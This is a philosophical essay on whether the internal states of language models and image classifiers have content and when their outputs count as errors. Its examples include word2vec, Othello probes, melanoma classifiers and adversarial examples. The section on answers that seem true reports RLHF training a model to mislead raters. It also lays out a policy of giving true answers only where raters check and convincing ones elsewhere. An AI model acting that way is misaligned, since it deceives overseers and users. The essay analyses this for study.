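The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise. A system whose task is to produce words need not use information about anything else, but it may. On accounts like Shea's, the content of its states depends on how it actually succeeds. A child who earns smiles by saying "dog" does so by detecting dogs. To find out whether a language model does something similar, we have to look at the algorithm that training produced.

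### A case where the content is about words

The algorithm is easiest to examine in word2vec, a 2013 program that learns a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, for each word. Mallory starts with it because, unlike later language models, it has no fine-tuning and no attention heads, which relate each word to others in the text. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes word2vec as a shallow network that predicts either a word from its neighbours or the neighbours from the word.

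In the second version, each word has two vectors, one for when it is the word in question and one for when it is a neighbour. Suppose "itchy" occurs near "rash" in the text. The program also draws another word at random, say "parliament". It scores each pairing by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results, and the S-shaped rule turns the score into a probability that the pairing is genuine. The loss is

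−ln(probability for "itchy") − ln(1 − probability for "parliament")

If the vectors are (1, 0) for "rash", (0.5, 1) for "itchy" and (1, −1) for "parliament", the score for "rash" is 0.5 with "itchy" and 1 with "parliament". The probabilities are 0.62 and 0.73, and the loss is 1.79. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program moves the vector for "rash" towards "itchy" and away from "parliament", to about (0.95, 0.11), which lowers the loss to 1.64.

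We can calculate where this process ends. Suppose that "rash" has 10,000 neighbours in the whole collection, and that one word in every thousand is "itchy". If the program draws one random word for each genuine neighbour, it will pair "rash" with "itchy" about 10 times by chance. If the text itself pairs them 200 times, the upward and downward pushes on the score balance when

200 × (1 − *p*) = 10 × *p*

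This gives a probability *p* of about 0.95 and a score of ln(200/10), or about 3. When the vectors are long enough to fit every pair, each score therefore measures how many times more often than chance the two words occur together.

Mallory concludes that the descriptive contents of these embeddings are facts about the contexts in which words appear. The argument uses a consumer-based theory like Millikan's. Here the consumer is the step that turns vectors into predictions, and it succeeds if "rash" appears in the contexts its vector implies, whether or not rashes itch. Mallory also holds that embeddings both describe and direct. Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", and a standard example is a hen's food call, which both indicates food and brings the chicks to it.

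Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Mallory argues that transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations of their contents. If the contents are facts about contexts, this shift matches a change in the contexts where the words usually appear and need not be about royalty or sex. The contents can therefore differ a lot from what a person would naturally read into the vectors. *Integrating Linguistic Theory* makes the related point that words with similar vectors need not have similar meanings. For example, "hot" and "cold" tend to appear in the same contexts.

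I find this convincing for word2vec, for two reasons that do not extend to larger models. The program goes straight from one word to its neighbours, so the explanation of its success involves only words. And the vector for "rash" is a row of stored weights that is the same for every user, so it cannot be wrong about one person's calf. By contrast, a large language model has many layers between the words it takes in and the word it predicts, and S occurs on particular occasions. *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment* (2019) notes that any network with words as input must turn them into vectors, whatever its task, and that these vectors contain the information that is useful for that task. If the task changes, the content may change too.

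### The world's imprint on text

In the version of their paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the states of some language models are about the world, even if the models learn only from text. Like Dretske, they require that a state carry information about something in the world and that selection kept the state because it carries that information.

Suppose people describe 100 calves, 50 of which have a rash, and write "rash" for 45 of those 50 and for 5 of the others. If S becomes active exactly when the word appears, a calf whose description activates S has a 90 per cent chance of having a rash, compared with 50 per cent for the whole group. S therefore carries information about the calves' skin, which the model has contact with only through what people write. But S correlates even better with the word, which brings back the problem of distal content.

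Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on chains of this kind too. Most of us have never come across enriched uranium, but our thoughts can still refer to it because we learned of it from others. They regard a language model as one more link in such a chain. *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025) objects that people who learn a word from a definition rely on other words whose meaning they learned through their own senses, and that a language model has no such words. In later comments on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model differs substantially from animals because it depends entirely on other people's contact with the world.

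They can accept this because they are asking whether the states have content of their own, and the chain explains only how the states came to have it. They also do not claim that language models understand anything. But the chain alone does not establish much. The word2vec vector for "rash" is also linked to skin by a chain that runs through writers, yet it seems to be about words. The second condition, selection, has to distinguish states that are about the world from states that are about words.

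### Fine-tuning for factual accuracy

The simpler of their arguments about selection concerns the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the answers people prefer. If it scores one answer 2 and another 1, its predicted probability that people will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Training then adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

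The argument is that people prefer answers that are true, as well as helpful and harmless, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. This training therefore preserves states that lead to true answers because they carry information about the world, and those states acquire the function of carrying that information. If S persisted for this reason, it could be about skin.

Jumbly Grindrod has objected that it would be odd if a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning determined whether a language model has content, since the model owes its impressive abilities to earlier training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that content and impressive output are separate matters, since simple animals have contentful states and a system could produce impressive text without having them. Dretske's rat example suggests another reply. A modest amount of learning recruited a brain state that the rat already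 had, and fine-tuning could similarly recruit states that training on prediction had already built.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different problem for the view that only fine-tuning confers content. Suppose a language model already handles conversation so well that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. The original, A, and the fine-tuned chatbot, B, are then identical, but the view implies that B's states are about the world and A's are not. If both models are copied and recopied across the internet, then on this view some copies will have content and others won't, even though their weights are all the same. Søgaard finds this absurd.

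Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a similar case, in which a model that has only learned to predict text ends up by coincidence with the weights of a fully trained one. They accept that its states would lack whatever content depends on fine-tuning. Anyone who bases functions on history has to accept such results, as with the accidental copy of the hospital's network. This is less of a problem for their view than it looks, because they also allow, more tentatively, that prediction may supply some content by itself, so A may still have some content.

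It may also be unclear which system has the function. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that many AI systems now combine a language model with stored memory, document searches and other tools, and that the content could belong to the model, a planning module or the whole system. Butlin's medical chatbot would probably be such a system, so the task of diagnosing patients may belong to the whole chatbot, while S belongs to a model inside it that engineers trained for many other purposes.

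### Answers that seem true

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts training on ratings with the evolution of frogs that catch flies. A frog whose fly detector responds to shadows goes hungry, so the flies help determine which detectors survive. A language model faces no such test, and according to Cojocariu its link to the world derives from that of the people who rate its answers.

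In practice, human ratings can diverge from the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes per item to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about a text or solved programming problems. They tested the model before and after training it on human feedback. The training made the model better at convincing people, but not at getting the answers right. Afterwards, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 per cent for the questions and 18.3 per cent for the programs.

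The objection is therefore that fine-tuning selects states for making answers convincing. A state that produces confident wording and plausible detail is rewarded whether the answer is true or false, so false answers are not failures, just as M's responses to the mislabelled keratoses were not.

The best reply is that raters can check some answers. Suppose that for each of 100 questions a model can give either the answer that would most convince a hurried reader or the true answer, and that the two coincide half the time. Raters check 40 of the questions and reward only true answers to them. For the other 60 they reward the convincing answer. Three policies then earn different numbers of rewards:

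| What the model does | Rewards on the 40 checked questions | Rewards on the 60 unchecked questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the convincing answer | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Always gives the true answer | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Gives the true answer where raters check, and the convincing one elsewhere | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The policy that earns the most reward is hardly honest, but a model can follow it only if some of its states distinguish true answers from false ones, at least on the questions that raters check. Training would keep these states because they track facts. The argument from fine-tuning can therefore survive the objection, but it has to be made separately for each subject. A state about kings of England may have accuracy conditions set by the facts, because raters can look up the answer. A state about the user's calf is a weaker candidate, because the rater usually cannot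 see the calf and must rely on what the user says.

Engineers also use rewards that don't depend on anyone's impression. A program can run and test the code a model writes, or compare a model's solution to a mathematical problem with the known answer. Code that crashes gets no reward, even if its comments are persuasive. These rewards address the worry about convincing mistakes, but the states they select would be about code and numbers, not skin.

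Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a prompt can also do part of what training does. In one experiment they discuss, researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with the codes screens use for those colours, such as 255, 0, 0 for red, then asked for the codes of other colours. Success depended on facts about colour, although no weights changed. Cojocariu objects that this process takes place even more plainly within language. It is also hard to see what the prompt stabilises, since the model returns to its earlier state when the conversation ends. If a function requires that something persist because it worked, the examples in the prompt provide at most a very short-lived function.

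### Othello

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that prediction without any ratings is most likely to be enough in formally constrained domains, such as board games, because when the rules leave few possibilities open, the best way to predict the next item may be to track whatever generates the sequence. Søgaard argues more generally that models have too little memory to store more than a fraction of their training text, so they have to guess, and guessing well requires modeling what lies behind the text.

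The board game Othello provides a test. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each new disc turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. The record of a game lists only the squares the players chose, so to know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out which discs have changed colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict the next move from about 20 million such lists, which a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. The network never received the rules or a picture of a board. After training, its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

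To check that the network had not simply memorised games, they removed every game that began with one of the four opening moves and trained a network on the rest. On games with that opening, it chose illegal moves 0.02 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to recover the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. They also changed the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, and checked whether the network's predictions now fitted the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the network made an average of 0.12 errors about which moves were legal, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. It did about as well with altered boards that no legal game could produce.

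These results are stronger evidence about selection than a probe alone would be. The untrained network lacked the board information, so training created it, and when the researchers changed that information, the predictions changed accordingly. The weights that carry it must therefore have been lowering the loss.

Later work helps to show what the states are about. The first probes needed a hidden layer of their own, because linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes recovered about 99 per cent of squares if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A given disc changes category at every turn, so the network seems to divide the board differently from a spectator. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of language models are partly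 "alien", because the models' training differs so much from any animal's history.

In *What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues trained a network on lists of Othello moves and pictures of the board. It predicted moves better than networks trained on only one kind of input, and changes irrelevant to the game disturbed its internal states less. However, adding images does not guarantee content about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that images give such content to CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, because the matching task provides no clear reason to track anything beyond what the match requires.

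Unlike ordinary text, a list of Othello moves fixes the board completely, so a network that processes the list correctly cannot be wrong about the board. The sentence about the user's calf was false, so a state about skin would have been wrong even if the model had processed every word perfectly. Othello is therefore good evidence that prediction can select for a hidden structure that explains a sequence, but much weaker evidence that prediction can make a state's accuracy depend on something the text might misreport.

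### Planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, tests whether a network that predicts well has learned the process behind its data. They simulated planets orbiting stars and trained a network of about 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. Its predictions for new orbits were almost perfect. Historically, good predictions of this kind came before an understanding of their cause. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that equals

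*G* × (mass of star) × (mass of planet) / (distance)²

If the planet is twice as far away, the force is a quarter as strong.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet. Its predictions for other planets were poor, although a few examples should have been enough for it to extend Newton's law to new cases if it had organised what it learned around that law. The formulas that best fitted its outputs bore no resemblance to Newton's law and differed from one sample of solar systems to another. They conclude that the network relies on rules of thumb specific to the task.

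Part of this failure may arise because the positions reveal almost nothing about a planet's mass. That mass cancels when we divide the force by it to get the planet's acceleration, *G* × (mass of star) / (distance)². Two planets of different masses can therefore follow practically the same path, so representing a planet's mass would hardly have lowered the loss. But distance does affect the path, and the formulas were wrong about distance too. A network can apparently predict an orbit very well by continuing a familiar curve, without any state that plays the role of force.

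They applied the same method to Othello, taking a network that had learned to predict moves and training it to reconstruct the board. The network often got some discs wrong, but the wrong board tended to allow the same next moves as the right one. This is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose probes showed that the information about the board is present. It suggests that the network's behaviour on a new task is organised around which next moves a position allows. Two boards that allow the same next moves have the same effect on the next prediction, so the loss on that prediction does not train the network to distinguish them. The difference between them matters only for predicting later moves.

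Prediction therefore selects for tracking the process that generated the data only to the extent that doing so lowers the loss more than the available shortcuts do. The rules of Othello leave few shortcuts, whereas a smooth orbit leaves many. Ordinary text probably includes subjects of both kinds. For S, this means that Butlin's conclusion is too general, because predicting what people write about rashes may sometimes require tracking the course of a disease, such as whether a rash that appeared on Monday would have faded by Friday. But we still cannot infer content about skin from fluent text about skin.

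If no state in the orbit network had the function of carrying information about force, the wrong forces the network gave after the extra training were not a case of a state misrepresenting gravity. The engineers' examples had only just made force something the network could get wrong.

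## What counts as an error on cases unlike the training data

Training strengthened M's effect on the output, which it did not do for the states of the orbit network. But in the training photographs, several things usually went together, such as malignancy, a ragged border, concern from the dermatologist and sometimes a ruler. A new photograph can have one of these without the others. If M becomes active for that photograph, whether M is in error depends on which of these things M represents.

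### The learning period

In 1981, before he based content on functions, Dretske proposed that a state gets its content during a learning period and can be in error only afterwards. Suppose a teacher shows a child dogs in good light until some state in the child's brain occurs when and only when there is a dog. Later, a fox in fog triggers the state, and the child, who has learned to rely on it, takes the fox for a dog.

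Cummins explains in *Covariance II* (1989) and the chapter after it that the state has to be a perfect indicator during this period, so that the probability of a dog, given the state, is 1. He doubts that any real learning meets this condition, since animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. The hospital's training did not meet it, because only 63 per cent of the photographs that activated M were labelled malignant.

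Fodor raised two objections in 1984, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that apply even if we relax this condition. One is that nothing marks the end of learning. Children use a word both rightly and wrongly for months before they settle on a usage, and perhaps they never stop learning it. The other is that a fox seen in fog just before the end of the learning period would have triggered the state too, so we could say that the child learned "dog or fox" and was right both times. Dretske can't reply that the teacher meant the child to learn "dog", because he wanted to explain content without assuming anyone's intentions.

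The objection about the boundary fails for a network with frozen weights, since the engineers can say exactly when the last update happened. The objection about the look-alike still applies, and is easier to support. We can only guess how a child would have responded to a fox shown earlier, but we can load the weights the hospital's network had one step before the end of training and run the new photograph through them. M will almost certainly become active then too, because one step changes the weights so little.

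Dretske's defender can reply that if a new photograph had been in the training set, it would have had a label too. Suppose the network gives 0.9 for the photograph. If a dermatologist had labelled it benign, the program would have pushed the output down sharply. On this reply, correction, not the date, separates dogs from foxes in learning. But nobody labelled the new photograph, so the training contains no correction for it. We can say only what label someone would have given it, which makes the account depend on the teacher again.

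### Practising on shrews

Cummins tells a story in which every training case is a look-alike. A tribe needs a mouse for a potion, but mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations, so the tribe teaches its children to catch mice by practising on shrews. One of these children, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews do not. Cummins holds that the state she enters when she sees a shrew means "mouse", so it has been false every time.

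The story is an argument against Fodor's solution to the disjunction problem. Fodor proposed that foxes trigger the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would trigger it even if foxes did not, and that this one-way dependence makes the state mean "dog". For Broomhilda, the dependence runs both ways. Nobody would have trained her on shrews without the need for mice, and she would not respond to mice without that training. Fodor replied that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. Cummins finds this reply ad hoc.

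Suppose that photographs of melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, are scarce, and that the hospital trains a network on photographs of silicone models. Broomhilda's state is connected with mice because she knows that mice and shrews differ, and because her tribe's purpose in training her concerns mice. The network has no counterpart to her knowledge, and the hospital's purpose played no part in the calculation that changed its weights. Judged only by what lowered the loss, the network's state is about silicone models, or about anything that looks like one. The verdicts then reverse. The state was right about every model, and its response to the first real melanoma is an error if the state is about silicone models, but correct if it is about anything that looks like one.

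### Ink on harmless moles

Dermatologists often mark a lesion with violet ink before a biopsy. In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested how such ink affects a network approved as a medical device in Europe (*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*). Its makers had trained it on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin growths, labeled with their diagnoses. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles. They then marked the skin, photographed the same lesions again, and cropped the ink out of the pictures.

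| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 |

The ink added 41 false alarms, but the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless mole fell only from about 0.97 to 0.92. The network could still tell most melanomas from harmless moles, and the ink mainly raised the scores of harmless moles above the threshold. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training photographs had ink beside them more often than moles did, though they did not show this.

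Suppose that the device has an internal state that responds to ink and raises the score. There are at least three things that it might be about:

| Occasion | "Violet ink" | "A lesion that worried a doctor" | "Melanoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor marks a melanoma for biopsy | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A doctor marks a suspicious mole that proves harmless | Accurate | Accurate | Inaccurate |
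| A researcher marks an unsuspicious mole for an experiment | Accurate | Inaccurate | Inaccurate |

If the researchers are right about the training photographs, most of the inked ones belonged in the top row. The experiment separated the candidates, which training had not done.

Engineers call this kind of response a shortcut, meaning that the network relies on something that accompanies the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. More recent studies still find shortcuts. Jin and Ghassemi (2025), in *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification under Diffusion-Based Perturbations*, used an image generator to add one artifact at a time to photographs, and found melanoma classifiers most sensitive to ink, rulers and patches. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) located individual units in a skin network that respond to a measurement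 scale, a blue plaster and reddened skin. The scale unit contributes slightly more to the answer "melanoma" than to other answers, which makes it a real counterpart of the ruler state discussed earlier.

Tests on familiar data do not show that such units are a problem. *CAMEO* (2026) notes that shortcuts go unnoticed when the test photographs resemble the training ones, and appear as differences in performance between skin tones, devices and clinics. A model's reliance on a shortcut can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), Janizek, Xu and colleagues added blue and purple marks to computer-generated pictures of skin and asked a model that accepts images and text whether the lesion was malignant. The marks raised the probability of "malignant" for both lighter and darker skin. With worked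 examples in the prompt, the marks still had this effect on darker skin but not on lighter skin.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks can also use cues that, unlike ink, people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes networks that identify a patient's race from medical images in which experts can see no sign of it. Such cues have been central to a debate about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer. In the best-known case, described in Buckner's *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), engineers added a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a panda, and the network then classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

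Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network often makes such mistakes by responding to something that really does predict the label. Many researchers had assumed that the mistakes came from accidental quirks of the training set. The paper defines a feature as any rule that turns an image into a number, and calls it useful if the number tends to agree with the label. Suppose the label is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and each feature is also +1 or −1. If a fine texture matches the label in 90 of 100 pictures, the average of label × feature is 0.8. If ear shape matches in 80, its average is 0.6. Now suppose someone can make tiny changes to each picture that reverse the texture but not the ear shape. In the worst case, the texture disagrees with the label in every picture and its average falls to −1, while ear shape's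 stays at 0.6. Ilyas and colleagues call features like the texture useful but non-robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust features, so it will use both.

To test this, they took a standard set of small photographs in ten categories and picked a random category for each one, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered each photograph slightly until a trained network put it in the chosen category, then labeled it with that category. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. A new network trained on these pictures still classified many unaltered photographs correctly. Because the labels were chosen at random, what people can see in the altered pictures did not predict them. The network must therefore have learned from the faint patterns added by the alterations, and the patterns that went with the label "cat"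 must also occur in photographs of real cats.

So a strange answer does not by itself show that a state is inaccurate. If the network's cat state is about the faint pattern, it is accurate for the altered dog, because the pattern is there, but if it is about cats, it is inaccurate. Ilyas and colleagues lean, at least in tone, towards not counting the answer as an error. They remark that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

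A rival account would give a different verdict. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) starts from the fact that networks often represent more features in a layer than it has units, so the features' patterns of activity overlap. For example, five features can share two units as directions 72 degrees apart. A fully active feature then adds about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, to the reading for each of its neighbours. If both neighbours of the gibbon feature are fully active, the gibbon reading is about 0.62 even though the picture shows no sign of a gibbon. In the study's experiments, altered inputs activated many interfering features at once, and networks trained to resist such alterations had about half as much interference.

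On this account, the gibbon state resembles the firing of the toad's T5.2 cells when an electrode stimulates them. Nothing that the state normally responds to is present, so it is inaccurate whichever content we choose. Both accounts may be true of the same network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that training on altered images makes a network drop the features that interfere most, and that in an artificial dataset these were exactly the non-robust ones. But the accounts still imply different verdicts on particular images. The relabelling experiment suggests a way to tell which account fits a collection of altered images. If a new network can learn something about real gibbons from the collection, the alterations contain a pattern that predicts gibbons. Otherwise, interference is the better explanation. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that others have constructed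 adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing about the real classes.

### Simple and natural properties

One way to choose between the candidates is to prefer the simplest or most natural property, and some preference of this kind is unavoidable. Nelson Goodman called things "grue" if they are green before a certain time or blue after it, and pointed out that every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue. In the same way, the hospital's photographs all fit both "malignant" and "malignant if photographed before the weights were frozen, and otherwise benign". Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that everyone who reasons from past cases has to exclude properties like grue, so it is unfair to count the problem against theories of content in particular.

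The preference for natural properties, which Schulte uses to favour objects over patterns on the retina, is less help with the ink because it leaves open which kind of naturalness matters. Violet ink is the simplest candidate to detect, but melanoma is arguably the more natural category, since its members share a biological cause. Buckner adds that people may find green more natural than grue only because evolution made their ancestors sensitive to some similarities and not others. A network has no such ancestry. The faint patterns might be real features of cats that people cannot perceive, or they might be artifacts like lens flare in a photograph, which can also be useful for prediction. He thinks researchers need a theory of such artifacts before they can tell.

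*Simplicity and elegance in Millikan's account of productivity* gives simplicity a more limited role. It uses Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition to show why it is difficult to pick one rule connecting a system's signs with what they stand for. Someone who has only added small numbers has given answers that also fit a rule on which any sum of larger numbers is 5. On the paper's account, simplicity can help us choose which rule to write down, but the rule only describes the features that determine content. If that is right, the simplicity of "ink" cannot be what makes a state about ink.

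### What explained success in training

In his own solution, Artiga first lists the properties needed to explain how the users of a state succeeded in the past. He then selects the property that best explains why the others occur together. Cystic fibrosis, for instance, explains why people with the disease tend to have both inflamed lungs and infertility, while neither symptom explains the disease.

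Suppose the list for the ink state is melanoma, an irregular look, a doctor's worry, ink and the label. Melanoma helps to explain the other four, the look explains three, the worry explains the ink and the label, and the ink explains none. So the state is about melanoma and is inaccurate for an inked harmless mole, the same result that Shea's condition gave for rulers. The response to the altered dog is also an error if being a cat explains why the faint pattern and the label "cat" occur together. On this account, the network trained on silicone models has a state about silicone models, because being made from a certain mould explains their look. Broomhilda's case would give the same kind of result if her knowledge and her tribe's purpose were left out.

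The result depends, however, on which properties we list and whether we count properties or cases. Suppose that 100 inked training photographs are labeled malignant and 80 of them show melanomas. Melanoma explains more of the properties, but only in those 80 photographs, whereas the irregular look explains the worry, the ink and the label in all 100. When some labels are wrong, the lesion's appearance is likely to explain the most cases.

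### What the network responds to

We could instead say that a state is about whatever the network in fact responds to. Experiments can establish what that is, as they did with Winkler's photographs. But this view brings back the disjunction problem, so the state could hardly ever be wrong.

It is also hard to say what a network responds to without choosing a description. Janizek and colleagues used a method that attaches English words to directions in a model's activity. It named two of them "tattoo" and "Purpura/Petechiae" (a kind of bleeding under the skin), but the images that activated them most showed ink marks. The researchers therefore treat the names as hypotheses to check by intervention.

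*From What to How* (2025) describes a simple skin classifier, trained on the output of an existing image network, in which a component for red hue counted as evidence against melanoma. When the researchers manipulated the red in the pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent. They then trained a new classifier while adding random signals along the red direction. The component still responded to red, but it now had less influence and counted in favour of melanoma. Its content stayed the same if content is what a component responds to, but changed from something like "harmless" to something like "dangerous" if content depends on how the component's use succeeds.

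### Dispositions that made a difference

If history fixes content, a state must still be able to represent something that the history did not include. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, describes a common objection to teleosemantics, that it seems not to allow for this. A toad can presumably see a worm even if none of its ancestors met one of exactly that size and colour.

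For such cases, Hundertmark, who criticises theories that do without history, identifies functions with the manifestations of dispositions that made a difference to evolutionary success. He rejects simplicity as the answer. Suppose a unit's activity equals a lesion's width in millimetres, and all the training lesions were between 2 and 12 millimetres wide. The unit's disposition to respond in proportion to width made a difference to the loss. If its activity is 15 for a lesion 15 millimetres wide, the unit manifests the same disposition and so represents a width that was absent from the training data.

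On this proposal, whether the response to ink counts as an error depends on the training set. If ink accompanied melanomas in the training photographs, raising the score in response to ink lowered the loss, so the device does what training shaped it to do when it raises the score of a harmless inked mole. If the training photographs contained no ink, the response is a by-product of some other disposition, perhaps a response to the blue pigment in some melanomas, and ink triggers it by accident. The response to ink would then have no function of its own, and the state would be wrong about a mole with no blue pigment.

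Researchers can control whether responding to a feature could lower the training loss. *ICON decomposition* (2026) used 25,331 photographs of skin conditions and inserted an artifact into some of the images of one diagnosis. Its networks relied on the artifact to different degrees. Because the researchers planted the correlation, we know that responding to the artifact could lower the loss, which remains a conjecture for the ink in Winkler's study. The same reasoning separates the two accounts of adversarial examples. Responding to a faint pattern that predicts labels can lower the loss, whereas leakage between features is more likely to be a side effect of training.

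But the proposal determines only which responses training selected. The response to ink would have made a difference because ink was associated with melanoma, so a state with this history could represent either one. And if the width unit gives 12 for every lesion wider than 12 millimetres, "matches the width" and "matches the width up to 12" describe its disposition in ways that fit the training equally well. Giving 12 for the 15-millimetre lesion is an error only under the first description.

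### Accepting that nothing decides

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that simple representations may have no single content. Philosophers disagree about how to pick out the content of the frog's state and about which content a good theory ought to pick out. He thinks the best explanation for this disagreement is that the state has no single content.

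He compares this with vagueness. There is no exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, but a man with no hair is bald. If it is indeterminate whether the ink state represents ink, a doctor's worry or melanoma, then its response to an inked harmless mole is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. But if it occurs for a harmless mole that has no ink and would not worry a doctor, it is wrong on all three interpretations. Training could therefore make some responses errors without settling every case.

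Bergman reports the philosopher Manolo Martínez's observation that contents close to the stimulus make a state true more often, while contents close to the animal's needs make its truth more valuable. The device flagged 81 of the inked lesions. If a flag meant "ink", all 81 flags were true but of no use to the patient, whereas if it meant "melanoma", only 23 were true but those mattered a great deal.

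Bergman expects beliefs to avoid the problem because people reason with them. A network might partly avoid it in a similar way. If it had separate states for ink and melanoma, and disregarded ink when the lesion looked harmless, its own processing would distinguish the two.

### What engineers mean by an error

Engineers count the 58 flags on inked moles as errors without settling any of this. In the usual mathematical set-up, pairs of images and labels come from a fixed distribution, and a classifier is wrong when its answer differs from the label. Calling an answer wrong on an unlabelled image assumes that the image has a correct label that nobody has written down.

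Calling an output an error on images unlike the training data also assumes that the question stays the same when the photographs change. Suppose that 40 training photographs show ink and all 40 are of melanomas. One network classifies by the lesion alone, and another also classifies everything with ink as melanoma. If both are right about every training photograph, they can have exactly the same loss. On Winkler's 107 inked benign moles, the first could be right every time and the second would be wrong every time. The training loss doesn't distinguish the two networks, but engineers judge the first to be better because they take the question to be whether the patient has melanoma, at the new clinic as well as the old one.

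Experimenters sometimes decide which property the question concerns. Janizek and colleagues trained models on simple artificial pictures with two features, such as colour and shape, that were both related to the answer. They called one feature reliable because its relation to the answer stayed the same in the test, and the other spurious because they had reversed its relation. They could have swapped the two, since nothing about colour or shape itself makes either one reliable. Researchers who study adversarial examples assume that a small alteration doesn't change the label. This is reasonable for a photograph of a panda, because the altered photograph still shows a panda.

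Janizek and colleagues drew marks on computer-generated skin and compared the model's answers with and without the ink. The images showed no real patient, so there was no diagnosis to check the answers against. The model's answer changed when only the ink did, and they could call this a fault because they already knew from medicine that ink does not make a lesion malignant.

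## Other sources of the standard: designers, users, structure and interpretation

Engineers could call the flags on inked moles mistakes because they knew what the device was for. A network's states may therefore get their accuracy conditions from the purposes of the people who build and use it, with training only a means to those purposes. Other philosophers derive accuracy conditions from a match between the network's internal structure and the world's, from the community whose words a system uses, or from whoever interprets it. Some deny that a network's states have content at all.

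### Designers and users

On Shea's definition, an outcome can be a task function because a designer intended the system to produce it. A thermostat can therefore have the function of keeping a room warm although nothing selected or trained it. But this clause falls outside the naturalistic part of his theory, because intentions already have content. A designer's intention that a network detect cancer is itself about cancer, so using such intentions to explain content in general would be circular. This is a serious objection to a theory of content in toads or people, but it matters much less for a network, because it may be enough to trace the network's content back to minds that already have content.

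Neural networks raise a different obstacle. The engineer who builds a thermostat chooses the metal strip and knows what it does, but nobody chose M, the state that becomes active for most of the photographs labelled malignant. Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work. If so, the hospital's intentions could set a standard by which the network's output is wrong about a mole, but not one by which M is wrong.

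*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, answers Hurshman with the example of Roman concrete. Roman builders wanted concrete that would survive in seawater. Theirs does, because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture, which no Roman could have known. The paper holds that the minerals still had the function of forming these structures, because that was how they contributed to what the builders wanted. It generalises the point in two definitions:

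- A system has the **deployment function** of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

If the hospital uses its network to find cancers, and M contributes by carrying information about malignancy, then M's function is to carry that information, regardless of how the network was trained.

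The deployment account has a clear advantage with the harmless keratoses that dermatologists consistently labelled malignant. Training gave no basis for calling M's responses to them errors, but on the deployment account each of those responses is an error because it does not help find cancers. The account also gives accuracy conditions to the network whose weights match the hospital network's by chance, once someone uses it for diagnosis.

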